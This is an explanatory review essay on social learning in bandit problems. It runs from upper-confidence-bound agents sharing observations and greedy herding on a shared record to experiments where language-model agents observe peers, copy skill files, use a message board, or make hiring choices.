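Chawla and colleagues build on the upper-confidence-bound rule, a standard way for a lone learner to balance exploring and exploiting. In each round, the learner gives every arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest one:

score = average payoff so far + √(α ln t / n)

Here t is the round number, n is how often the learner has pulled the arm, and α sets how strongly it explores. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the learner pulls the arm and grows slowly while the learner doesn't pull it, so the learner never permanently rules out an arm.

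Suppose arm A pays 1 coin 60 per cent of the time, arm B pays 1 coin 40 per cent of the time, and α is 2. A learner has pulled A 100 times and B 10 times, and the averages so far match the true rates. The scores are 0.91 for A and 1.37 for B, so the learner pulls B. If B keeps averaging 0.4, the learner goes back to A once it has pulled B 38 times in total.

The smaller the gap between two arms, the more pulls it takes to tell them apart. The number of times the learner pulls a bad arm is proportional to ln T divided by the square of the gap, where T is the number of rounds. Each of these pulls adds the gap to the regret, so the regret from that arm is proportional to ln T divided by the gap, and it grows more slowly as the game goes on. For arms A and B, no rule that eventually does well on every bandit can keep regret much below 2.47 × ln T in a long game, which is about 23 coins over 10,000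 rounds.

### Ten learners for little more than the price of one

It doesn't matter who makes the pulls that show B to be worse, as long as everyone sees the results. If ten agents pool all their observations, they are in effect one learner with ten times as many pulls. If they are isolated, each has to discover separately that B is worse. The formula for the lowest achievable regret gives these figures for 10,000 rounds:

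| | Total regret | Regret per agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23 | 23 |
| Ten isolated agents | 227 | 23 |
| Ten agents that pool everything | 28 | 2.8 |

The pooled total is slightly higher than for one agent because it grows with the logarithm of the number of pulls, and the group makes 100,000 pulls rather than 10,000. Agents that choose at the same time may also all pull B before any of them sees the others' results, but the resulting loss does not grow with the length of the game.

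Chawla and colleagues proved that in a long game with N agents, each agent's regret is at best about N times smaller than it would be alone, even if every agent sees everything the others do and earn.

### What limited communication costs

Pooling all observations requires a lot of communication. In Chawla and colleagues' algorithm, an agent occasionally contacts another at random and receives only the name of an arm.

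Each agent starts with a short list of arms, made up of its own share, which it never drops, and two extra arms. It uses the upper-confidence-bound rule to choose from this list. Occasionally, it queries another agent for the arm that agent has pulled most in the latest phase. If that arm is not on its list, it adds the arm and drops the less-used of its two extra arms.

This works because the best arm is always on at least one agent's list. That agent comes to pull it most often and recommends it, and the recommendation spreads through the group. An agent that drops the best arm by mistake will eventually get the recommendation again. Once every agent has the best arm and recommends nothing else, the lists stop changing, and each agent only has to rule out the few bad arms on its own list.

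In one simulation, 25 agents shared 75 arms, and each agent had a list of five. After the best arm had spread among the agents, each had four bad arms to rule out instead of 74. If all the bad arms were equally bad, the part of an agent's regret that grows with time would be about 18 times smaller than for an agent playing alone.

Chawla and colleagues describe the saving as a factor of order N, but that holds only when there are at least about as many arms as agents. Agents that send each other only the names of arms can divide up the arms, but they can't share the work of testing a single arm. With two arms and ten agents, every list would contain both arms, and the agents would save nothing. Agents that pool their payoffs would still save almost tenfold.

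Limited communication delays the spread of information about the best arm, so agents lose some reward. This loss does not keep growing with the length of the game, provided that messages don't become too rare and information can eventually pass between any two agents, directly or through others. The size of the loss depends on the network. Suppose each agent can ask for 10 messages in the first 1,000 rounds and 100 in the first million. If agents can contact anyone, the network's contribution to the upper bound on lost reward grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of agents. If they are arranged in a ring and can contact only their two neighbours, doubling the number of agents multiplies that contribution by roughly eight.

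In simulations where each agent could ask for only about 20 messages in a million rounds, the agents still had much less regret than isolated ones. The proofs assume that the arms never change, so they do not cover restless bandits.

### From competition to cooperation

Agents with different owners may not want to help each other. *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (Brânzei and Peres, 2019) models two players who choose between the same two arms, a safe one with a known success rate and a risky one with an unknown rate. Each player tries to maximize their own total reward plus λ times the other's. At λ = −1 the players compete, and each tries to maximize their lead over the other. At λ = 0 they are neutral and care only about their own reward, and at λ = 1 they cooperate to maximize their joint total. Players see each other's choices but not each other's rewards.

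The model allows any λ between −1 and 1, but the main results cover only these three values. These results compare how good the known arm must be before players stop trying the risky one. For a lone player, this cut-off is the Gittins index of the risky arm.

Suppose the risky arm's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the game has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. The risky arm then pays off half the time on average, and a lone player should try it if the known arm's success rate is below 0.70. Brânzei and Peres's general bounds give:

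| Players | When they try the risky arm |
|---|---|
| Competing | Always if the known arm's rate is below 0.54, never if it is above 0.61 |
| Neutral | At least one does if the rate is below 0.70; above that, never trying it is an equilibrium |
| Cooperating | Also at rates slightly above 0.70, but never above 0.97 |

Competitors explore less because a rival can copy what they learn. Suppose Alice tries the risky arm first. Bob can stay on the known arm for the first two rounds, then copy Alice's previous move in each later round. He benefits from what she learns, one round late, and avoids the first risky pull, on which she expected to lose. If the known arm is good enough, this puts Bob ahead, so neither player wants to go first.

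Competitors still explore a little because rewards are hidden. Alice knows the result of her first pull before Bob can infer anything from her next choice, and she can benefit from this brief lead. If rewards were visible, she would have no lead, and both players would do best to pull whichever arm had the higher expected payoff at that moment. They would then try the risky arm only if the known arm's rate was below 0.50.

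Neutral players can learn from each other even though they see only each other's choices. Brânzei and Peres proved that when the known arm's rate is between the competitors' cut-off and the lone player's, both neutral players in any equilibrium without empty threats earn strictly more than they would alone. If they did not, a player could wait for the other to explore and then play as if competing, which in this range earns more than the explorer gets.

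When rewards are visible, neutral players face the free-riding problem found in strategic-experimentation models. Hiding rewards need not worsen this problem if players can communicate. Brânzei and Peres cite a result by Heidhues, Rady and Strack that players who see each other's choices but not each other's rewards can sustain the best symmetric plan for the group in equilibrium if they can also send free messages.

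Cooperating players explore more because each result is useful to both. The proven increase in the cut-off is tiny, less than 0.002 in the example. But the proof covers only a crude plan in which one player explores and the other copies, so the real cut-off could be much higher.

Brânzei and Peres also proved that competing and neutral players eventually settle on the same arm, though it may be the worse one, while cooperating players don't always do so. In one equilibrium between cooperating players, both know which arm is better, but Bob returns to the worse one every few rounds because Alice threatens to abandon the better arm for ever if he stops. Both would earn more without this arrangement.

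### When a shared record is not enough

Pooling observations helps a group of upper-confidence-bound learners because their rule makes them explore. Customers also pool observations through online reviews, but each may buy a product only once and has no reason to try a doubtful one to inform later customers. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, studied this situation with agents who arrive one at a time, see all earlier choices and rewards, pull one arm and leave.

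A greedy agent pulls the arm with the higher average so far. Suppose greedy agents share a record that starts with one trial of each of two arms, which succeed 60 and 40 per cent of the time. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better arm fails its first trial and the worse arm succeeds. The better arm's average is then 0, and the worse arm's average can fall but never reach 0, so no agent tries the better arm again.

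The group can also settle on the worse arm after both first trials fail, which happens with probability 0.24. Agents then choose at random until one arm succeeds, and everyone stays with that arm from then on. It is the worse arm 40 per cent of the time. This raises the chance of settling on the worse arm to at least 0.256, so the average loss is at least 0.05 coins per agent for ever. Over 10,000 agents the total is about 510 coins, compared with roughly 23 for the best possible rule. The cause is the same as in the hot stove effect, but here one unlucky result misleads everyone who reads the record.

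More initial trials can be slow to reduce the risk that agents lock onto the worse arm. With ten trials of each arm, the chance that the better one fails every time is only about 0.0001, but a less extreme run of bad luck can also mislead agents. Banihashem and colleagues proved that when the arms are close in quality, the risk shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of initial trials, so quadrupling the trials may only halve it.

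The result also covers agents who are somewhat optimistic or pessimistic about arms with little data. Pessimists fail about as often as greedy agents. If every agent adds a bonus for uncertainty, the chance of failure falls steeply as the bonus rises. But it stays above zero unless the bonus grows with the number of agents, as it does in the upper-confidence-bound rule.

However, a few optimistic agents can be enough to protect everyone who reads the record. If only one agent in ten is optimistic, the group may take up to about ten times as long to gather the same evidence, but the remaining risk of failure is of the same order as if all of them were.

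Greedy agents can also succeed without any explorers if their circumstances differ enough. An arm that looks bad to most agents may look best to an agent in unusual circumstances, and the others then learn from that agent's result. The proofs require strong assumptions about how payoffs depend on circumstances.

### Agents that stay for a few rounds

Real customers often return, and someone using an AI system may try several prompts. Such people have a reason to explore early, because they can later use what they learn. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, asked whether this exploration is enough in total for the group.

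If each arm always pays the same amount and an agent counts only the better of its two results, the first agent tries both arms and everyone afterwards knows which is better. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins proved that the group can still fail to learn which arm is better when payoffs are random.

The main theorem assumes that each agent controls m rounds, where m is at least 2. There are two arms, which give a reward of 1 or 0. Pulling an arm has a small cost, and agents can skip a round instead. All agents start with the same beliefs, equivalent to having already seen some successes and failures on each arm, and under these beliefs one arm looks better than the other. Every agent sees the full record and plans its own rounds optimally. Its score can be the sum, the best or the worst of its results, or any other measure that does not depend on their order and never falls when a result improves.

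Under these assumptions, the arm that looked worse at the start always has a positive probability of being better by a fixed margin, but the agents pull it only a limited number of times, no matter how many arrive. Average regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of agents.

The limit on the number of pulls shows why. Suppose the doubtful arm's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so agents initially estimate it at 50 per cent, and each agent has five rounds. The limit is then five pulls. If all five fail, the estimate drops to 1 in 7. Even if the next agent pulled the arm four times and succeeded every time, the estimate would rise only to 5 in 11, or 45 per cent. As long as the other arm still looks better than 50 per cent, neither this agent nor the one after it can learn enough in five rounds to benefit from switching.

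An arm with a true success rate of 80 per cent, though, has only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of failing five times in a row. The theorem's lower bound on the probability of failure shrinks exponentially as agents stay for more rounds, but nobody knows how fast the actual probability shrinks. For a finite number of agents who each stay for many rounds, the expected loss could be small.

The theorem also leaves out several cases. If the order of results matters, the proof covers only agents with two rounds. With more than two arms, the proof holds only if two of them look much better than the rest at the start. When agents see only part of the record, the question is open even for agents who make a single choice.

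If agents can't skip rounds and only their best result counts, the group learns successfully. An agent whose first pull succeeds already has the best possible score, so it loses nothing by trying the other arm. The proof assumes that it then chooses between the arms at random.

### Learning whom to follow

The agents in these models can see each other's payoffs. A personal assistant may see what other assistants choose but not how satisfied their users are, and those users may want different things. Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026) designed a learner for this setting in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*.

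The learner first uses its own payoffs to calculate how likely each arm is to be the best. If it chose arms with these probabilities, it would be following Thompson sampling, another standard rule for a lone learner. It also estimates how often each neighbour chooses each arm, giving more weight to recent choices. It then gives neighbour i the score:

Z(i) = sum over arms of [own probability × (neighbour's probability)^(1/c)]

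The setting c controls how much the learner relies on its own experience. The learner scores itself in the same way and follows whoever has the highest score. Mirzaei and colleagues derive this rule by minimising free energy, a quantity from physics that is lowest when Z is highest. If the learner follows a neighbour, it chooses each arm with probability proportional to that arm's term in the sum.

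Suppose a learner thinks three arms have a 50, 30 and 20 per cent chance of being best. One neighbour chooses the first arm 90 per cent of the time, and another chooses the third arm 90 per cent of the time. Both split the rest of their choices evenly between the other two arms. If c is 0.5, the first neighbour scores 0.41, while the second neighbour and the learner each score 0.16. The learner follows the first neighbour and chooses the first arm more than 99 per cent of the time. If the learner's own experience had favoured no arm, the two neighbours would have had equal scores, so the learner needs some experience of its own before it can tell a useful neighbour from a misleading one.

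Like the participants in Najar and colleagues' experiments, this learner trusts those who agree with it, which could trap it if its early experience was misleading. Mirzaei and colleagues avoid this by giving every arm a small chance of being chosen. They proved that the learner eventually settles on either its own policy or an expert's, and that by then both favour the best arm.

The researchers tested the new learner mainly on ten arms over 2,000 rounds. When its only neighbour chose at random or always chose the worst arm, it did about as well as Thompson sampling alone, while an earlier algorithm that assumes others choose well did badly. Watching another learner reduced its regret even when that learner used a weaker method. When the neighbour always chose the best arm, the earlier algorithm tended to do better unless the researchers adjusted the new learner's settings.

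Each simulated group had only one such learner. The others ignored it, as in Yoshida and colleagues' game, so the tests do not show what would happen if everyone copied.

### Learners that acquire copying

Mirzaei and colleagues built copying into their algorithm. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether neural networks would learn to copy simply because it earned more reward. Their agents moved around a grid and had to visit three identical-looking goals in an order that changed from game to game. An agent earned 1 point for the first goal it reached and for each later goal it reached in the right order, and lost 1.5 points for a wrong one. The game is not a bandit, but agents face the same choice between searching for themselves, which can lose them points, and watching another agent.

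Ordinary learners did not copy, even when trained alongside experts. They all learned to visit one goal and then stop. These learners adjust their behaviour based on their own rewards, so they learn nothing from seeing an expert succeed in a game where they earn no reward themselves.

Ndousse and colleagues also trained the networks to predict what they would see next. Doing this well requires anticipating where the expert will go. Some of these learners still failed completely, but most earned more reward than the experts. They waited while an expert found the right order and took the penalties for wrong guesses, then followed. No one had programmed them to free-ride; they learned to do it because it earned more than searching.

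The learners also became dependent on the experts. One learner that always trained with experts could at first solve the task alone, but after about 500,000 games it began to lose this ability. Without an expert to watch, it avoided exploring. When Ndousse and colleagues switched it to 75 per cent solo games and 25 per cent games with experts, it learned to do well in both. It did better alone than agents that had never seen an expert, because those agents had never discovered the right strategy.

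Later simulations suggest that how much learners depend on an expert also varies with how copying enters the learning process. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026), simpler learners searched a grid for rewards, with an expert present for the first 10 of 20 games. Learners that treated the expert's moves as rewarding, as in value shaping, kept performing well after the expert left.

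Other learners used a form of decision biasing, in which the expert's position influenced each move but not the learner's estimates. Those that learned only which moves had been rewarded did worse after the expert left than similar learners that never had an expert. Learners that also built a map of the grid kept improving and eventually overtook the value shapers. The expert had led them through useful places, and the map let them plan new routes on their own.

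In all these experiments the expert already knows the task or can solve it without help. Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, simulated agents that learned from others with the same limitations. The agents had to learn which mushrooms were edible from features such as colour and spots, and could notice only a limited number of features at once.

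Agents with moderate abilities gained the most from social learning. When agents noticed very little, their neighbours knew too little to be worth learning from. In simple environments, such agents sometimes died sooner if they updated their beliefs from their neighbours than if they ignored them. Agents that noticed nearly everything could learn well enough alone. Among less capable agents, natural selection favoured copying the most successful individual, while among more capable ones it favoured following the majority.

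## Language-model agents that can observe each other

A language model can play a bandit without training on the game. It reads the rules and its past payoffs, reasons in text about what to do, and names an arm. Developers measure this reasoning in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent that reasons at length about whom to copy has fewer tokens left for other work.

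Jha and colleagues built this trade-off into a bandit task. Each agent worked for its own reward, and observing and acting drew on the same token budget. They mainly asked whether agents that could observe each other earned more than the same number of agents working alone, when both groups used the same total number of tokens. Reward per token isn't enough to answer this, because an agent can raise it by stopping its search once further search adds little reward.

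### Ten agents and 25 arms

Ten copies of a model played a 25-armed bandit for 100 rounds. The arms' average payoffs stayed fixed and came from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the best of the 25 arms had an expected payoff of about 3.8. Each agent had 4,096 tokens per round and could look at one peer's latest arm and payoff before pulling an arm. Observing didn't use up the agent's turn, whereas it did in the Rendell tournament, but an agent that ran out of tokens before pulling earned nothing that round.

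Jha and colleagues first checked that observing peers' choices was useful. They compared a program that used the upper-confidence-bound rule only to choose arms with one that also used it to decide whether to observe a peer, and which one. The second program earned 25.7 more points per agent over the game, mainly because it found good arms sooner. The gain remained when payoffs changed every 25 rounds but weakened when they changed every 10, although both programs knew when the changes would come.

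Three small open models showed no clear gain:

| Model | Total reward alone | Change in total reward with observation | Change in reward per round at equal token cost (standard error) | Change in reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | about 190 | +1.5% | +0.14 (0.33) | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | about 125 | +4.0% | +0.37 (0.34) | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | about 300 | −20.7% | −1.24 (0.45) | −52% |

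A player who chose at random would earn about 100 points, so Ministral did only slightly better than chance even when playing alone. Qwen and Ministral earned about as much with observation as without it but used more tokens. GPT-OSS earned less with observation and used more tokens. Only its drop in reward per token was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The comparison with the program makes the models' lack of gain look more certain than it is. The experiment used only eight sets of arms, and the standard error of the change in total reward was 20 points for Qwen and 27 for Ministral. According to the paper's power calculation, the experiment could reliably detect only gains above about 65 points for Qwen and 87 for Ministral. Either model could therefore have gained as much as the program did without the experiment detecting it.

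The program also observed its peers without using any tokens. Its gain shows that peers' choices contained useful information, but not that this information justifies the reasoning a language model needs to extract it.

### Too few arms and unfinished turns

When a GPT-OSS agent pulled a copied arm, that arm was better than any the agent had found on its own in 93 per cent of the cases where the two could be compared. Jha and colleagues traced the agents' poor results to two causes other than copying bad arms.

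The first problem was too little exploration. Once GPT-OSS agents could see good arms in use, they converged on them and stopped trying the rest, so the group used far fewer arms than a group of solo agents. Qwen groups also used fewer arms for much of the game.

The second was that agents spent their budget before acting. Qwen agents that could observe completed a pull in 81 per cent of rounds, compared with 98 per cent for solo agents. They made better choices, earning roughly 23 per cent more per completed pull, but the missed turns offset nearly all of that gain, so their total reward was about the same as that of solo agents.

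The researchers then tried to fix each cause separately, without giving the agents more tokens. To prevent missed turns, they reserved half of each agent's budget for the pull. Qwen's observing agents then completed a pull in a larger share of rounds, an increase of 20 percentage points. To increase exploration, they blocked observation in a random 15 per cent of each agent's rounds and made the agent pull an arm it had neither tried nor seen, if any remained. GPT-OSS groups then spread their choices over more arms.

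Neither fix made observing agents reliably better than solo agents under the same rules. With the reserved budget, Qwen and Ministral did slightly better when observing than alone, but GPT-OSS still did worse. With forced search, Qwen's observing agents still did slightly worse than its solo agents, and Ministral's solo agents improved more than its observing ones.

One reason is that fixing one problem could worsen the other. Forced search raised Ministral's reward by 1.03 points per round for solo agents but only 0.33 for observing agents. It also reduced the share of completed pulls by 4 percentage points for solo agents and 12 for observing agents, who had more to reason about. The researchers applied the two fixes in separate runs, so agents that had to search could still run out of tokens.

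Forced search also lowers the scores of agents that already know a good arm. An untried arm yields about 1 point on average, so an agent earning 3 points a round would lose about 30 points over 15 forced searches, which is more than the program gained from observing. Ten agents under this rule would make up to about 150 forced pulls in total to explore only 25 arms. The agents needed a way to judge when another search was worthwhile, and neither fix supplied one.

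Less exploration did not always mean less reward. In a version with an unlimited number of arms, all three models found fewer arms themselves when they could observe each other. While payoffs stayed fixed, a group could keep using a few good discoveries, and GPT-OSS earned 0.82 points more per round than it did alone, though with a standard error of 0.47. The advantage almost disappeared when payoffs changed every 25 rounds.

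### Copying instructions and improving them

Agents in a bandit can share arms but can't improve them. In a second study, Jha and colleagues let agents write skill files, which are instructions an agent reads before a task. The tasks came from IFBench, a benchmark in which each answer must meet several requirements that a program can check. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise a file, retest one, copy the file a peer had just used, or do none of these. It then chose a file to use.

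The agents worked in groups of five, using either GPT-OSS-120B or GLM-5.3-Flash. They all learned from the same 100 tasks, and the researchers scored their files on 200 others. At equal token use, accuracy was higher when the agents could observe each other, by 0.1 percentage points for GPT-OSS and 1.0 points for GLM. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Observation changed how the agents learned. GLM agents copied in only 8 per cent of rounds. They were 1.3 points more accurate than solo agents on average over the run, but the solo agents had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS agents copied in 36 per cent of rounds and used a third fewer tokens than solo agents, with no clear difference in accuracy. Part of this saving came from the rules, which required an agent to test every new revision on all 100 tasks but provided the score of any file it copied.

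GLM agents did most of their copying early, so the researchers tested whether early copying was what helped them. They gave every agent four observations, either all in the first ten rounds or one in each quarter of the run. With spread-out observations, GLM's final accuracy was 2.4 points higher than with early ones and 3.0 points higher than when it learned alone. GPT-OSS had a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be chance.

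Agents that wait before observing others have more to copy. When GLM agents observed early, 21 per cent of the files they copied were still the starting file that everyone already had, compared with 4 per cent when they spread their observations out.

The agents built on each other's work. At the end of the run, 83 per cent of the files in use in GPT-OSS groups and 57 per cent in GLM groups had a history in which one agent copied another's revision and that agent or another then revised it further. But these files came from few original ideas. In GPT-OSS groups, all five agents' final files descended from a single first revision, while those of five solo agents descended from an average of 4.8. In GLM groups, the average was 2.3, compared with five for solo agents.

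This loss of variety did not measurably reduce accuracy, perhaps because the tasks never changed. If they had, a group whose files all came from one line would have had few earlier alternatives, much like the simulated groups that knew only one good arm when that arm's rewards fell.

Simple rules for copying did surprisingly well. One program chose at random between revising its agent's own files and copying a particular peer. It reached nearly the same final accuracy as a program that only searched alone, using about a quarter of the tokens. At equal cost, it was 1.6 points more accurate with GLM. A program that chose peers by their past scores had no clear advantage over random choice, possibly because copying had already made the peers' files very similar.

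### How language models and people explore

These groups could search narrowly because the agents copy each other, or because the models also search narrowly when alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared language models playing alone with people who had played the same bandits in earlier experiments. They fitted a model of choice in which a player values each arm at its estimated payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty. The size of the bonus measures directed exploration.

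People, models and algorithms all did well with two fixed arms and ten rounds. Their total regret differed by about the regret from one wrong choice. Models that reasoned before answering mixed directed and random exploration in roughly the same way as people.

The second bandit was restless, with four arms whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. The 31 people had the lowest regret in this task. The models chose more randomly and showed almost no directed exploration. Some models had a negative uncertainty bonus, so they avoided arms they knew little about. In a restless bandit, these include arms a player hasn't tried recently, whose payoffs may since have improved. Reasoning greatly reduced the models' regret but did not produce effective directed exploration.

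Zhang and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the gap between models and people may have closed. The comparison still helps explain the results from the 25-armed bandit. Reasoning improved agents' choices when it didn't count against a budget, but when reasoning and acting drew on the same limited budget, agents sometimes used it all on reasoning and could no longer act.

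Copies of the same model can also all start searching in the same place, a problem that groups of people mostly avoid. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) had 16 copies of GPT-OSS-120B search a map for high payoffs over 15 rounds. Each agent saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. Because the agents had the same instructions and had not yet seen any payoffs, they tended to start at the centre of the map, so the group learned little from its first round.

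The researchers then added one sentence telling agents to make their first choice at random. This raised the group's payoff by more than three times the largest payoff difference between any two of the eight communication networks they tested. He and colleagues also found that the agents' copying depended little on the payoffs they saw.

### What stronger models do with a message board

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 more recent models, including some of the strongest available. Five copies of the same model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. An agent could test each function at eight points of its choice. In some runs the agents also had a shared message board, but nobody told them to use it or to cooperate, and each agent's score depended only on its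 own predictions.

All five agents had the same eight functions, though they didn't know this at the start. If they pooled their results and tested different points, they would have 40 observations of each function instead of eight. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and always predicting zero scores about 0.5. Three models improved substantially:

| Model | Score without the board | Score with the board |
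|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The other models gained little or nothing. Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller Claude models posted no messages. Being good at the task did not ensure a gain. Working alone, Claude Fable 5.1 scored nearly as well as Argon, but in groups its agents mostly solved the problems by themselves and posted summaries too late to help.

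Timing may explain why Argon gained most. In one run that Eichhorn and colleagues examined closely, Argon agents planned their tests together before using them up. One agent asked the others to wait for its first results, and they then tested complementary points. In the matching Astra run, agents didn't share results until they had used seven of their eight tests per function, which was too late to divide the work. Two runs can only illustrate this explanation.

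In further tests with five models, the four that used the board posted more when they had functions in common, as theories of human social learning predict. The amount of information they could gather alone had a less consistent effect. Sol and Astra gained most from the board with 8 or 16 tests per function. They gained very little with 32, when they could manage better alone, and little with 4, when they most needed each other's results.

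The experiment shows that some strong models can pool their knowledge without being told to. It doesn't show that they would overcome free-riding, because the agents had little reason to free-ride. They gained nothing by leaving tests unused, sharing a result took only a few tokens, and no agent lost anything when another did well. The researchers also matched the agents they compared on the number of tests, but not on tokens used. We still don't know whether these models would keep searching in a bandit where each could earn more by leaving the search to others.

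### When people learn from AI that learns from people

Language models learn from text that people have written, and people increasingly learn from language models. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added this loop to Rogers' model of searchers and imitators. They simulated 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour had a 1 per cent chance of changing at each step. Searching worked 66 per cent of the time and carried a small penalty, but people could instead copy another person or an AI system without a penalty.

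At the end of each step, the AI system learned from the whole population. If 60 per cent of people knew the right behaviour, anyone who consulted the system in the next step had a 60 per cent chance of learning it. Average fitness settled at about 0.58, the same as in a population that could only search for the right behaviour individually. It stayed at that level when Collins and colleagues lowered the penalty for using the AI system, or made it more reliable, relative to copying a person.

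The reason is the same as in Rogers' model. As more people rely on the AI system, fewer search, so the system has less new information to pass on.

The same logic implies that people would lose if using AI made them worse at searching, because everyone's fitness settles at the level a searcher can reach. Collins and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI could make people worse at searching. By the paper's formula, if everyone's success rate at searching fell from 66 to 50 per cent, average fitness would fall from 0.58 to about 0.44.

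The AI system in this model only repeats what the population already knows. A system that made enough discoveries of its own could raise the average, because it would keep supplying new information even as more people relied on it. Critical learning, in which people search only when the system's answer fails, could also help if wrong answers were easy to spot.

### Hiring as a shared bandit

Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, gave people and language models the same shared bandit task, presented as a hiring problem. In each market, ten managers repeatedly chose among ten groups of job candidates, and each hire either succeeded or failed. Managers in some markets saw everyone's choices and results, while those in the rest learned only from their own hires.

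The managers were 2,000 people recruited online, copies of GPT-4o, or programs that used Thompson sampling. Managers played only with others of their own kind, so the experiment compares people with models but does not show what happens when they play together.

When one group of candidates was better than the rest, sharing raised total reward by 17 per cent for people, 4.8 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for the programs. But people played 50 rounds, while GPT-4o played 200 and the programs 1,000. In a shorter game, managers spend a larger share of the rounds looking for the best group, so finding it quickly matters more. The figures therefore do not show that people were the best at using shared information.

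When all ten groups were equally good, sharing results did not increase rewards, but it made hiring much more uneven. In over 78 per cent of markets where people shared results, one group received more than half of the final-round hires. GPT-4o managers who shared results made about 80 per cent of their hires from a single group, while those who worked alone gave each group between 5 and 15 per cent. The programs also concentrated their hires, though less strongly.

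Early luck causes this by misleading all the managers who share a record, just as it misled the greedy agents in Banihashem and colleagues' model. Luck can also mislead managers who work alone, but they come to favour different groups, so their errors partly cancel out across the market.

This herding doesn't hurt the managers, because every group is equally good, but it shuts out most candidates. Gao and Bai conclude that GPT-4o produced the most unequal markets, despite its training to be fair. The different game lengths make this comparison uncertain too. The researchers' system also gave GPT-4o summaries of the results, which people did not receive.

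A later version of the study, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, adds hiring professionals and reports the same pattern for them. In the original study, Gao and Bai found that more exploratory choice rules and more optimistic starting beliefs reduced the concentration but did not remove it.
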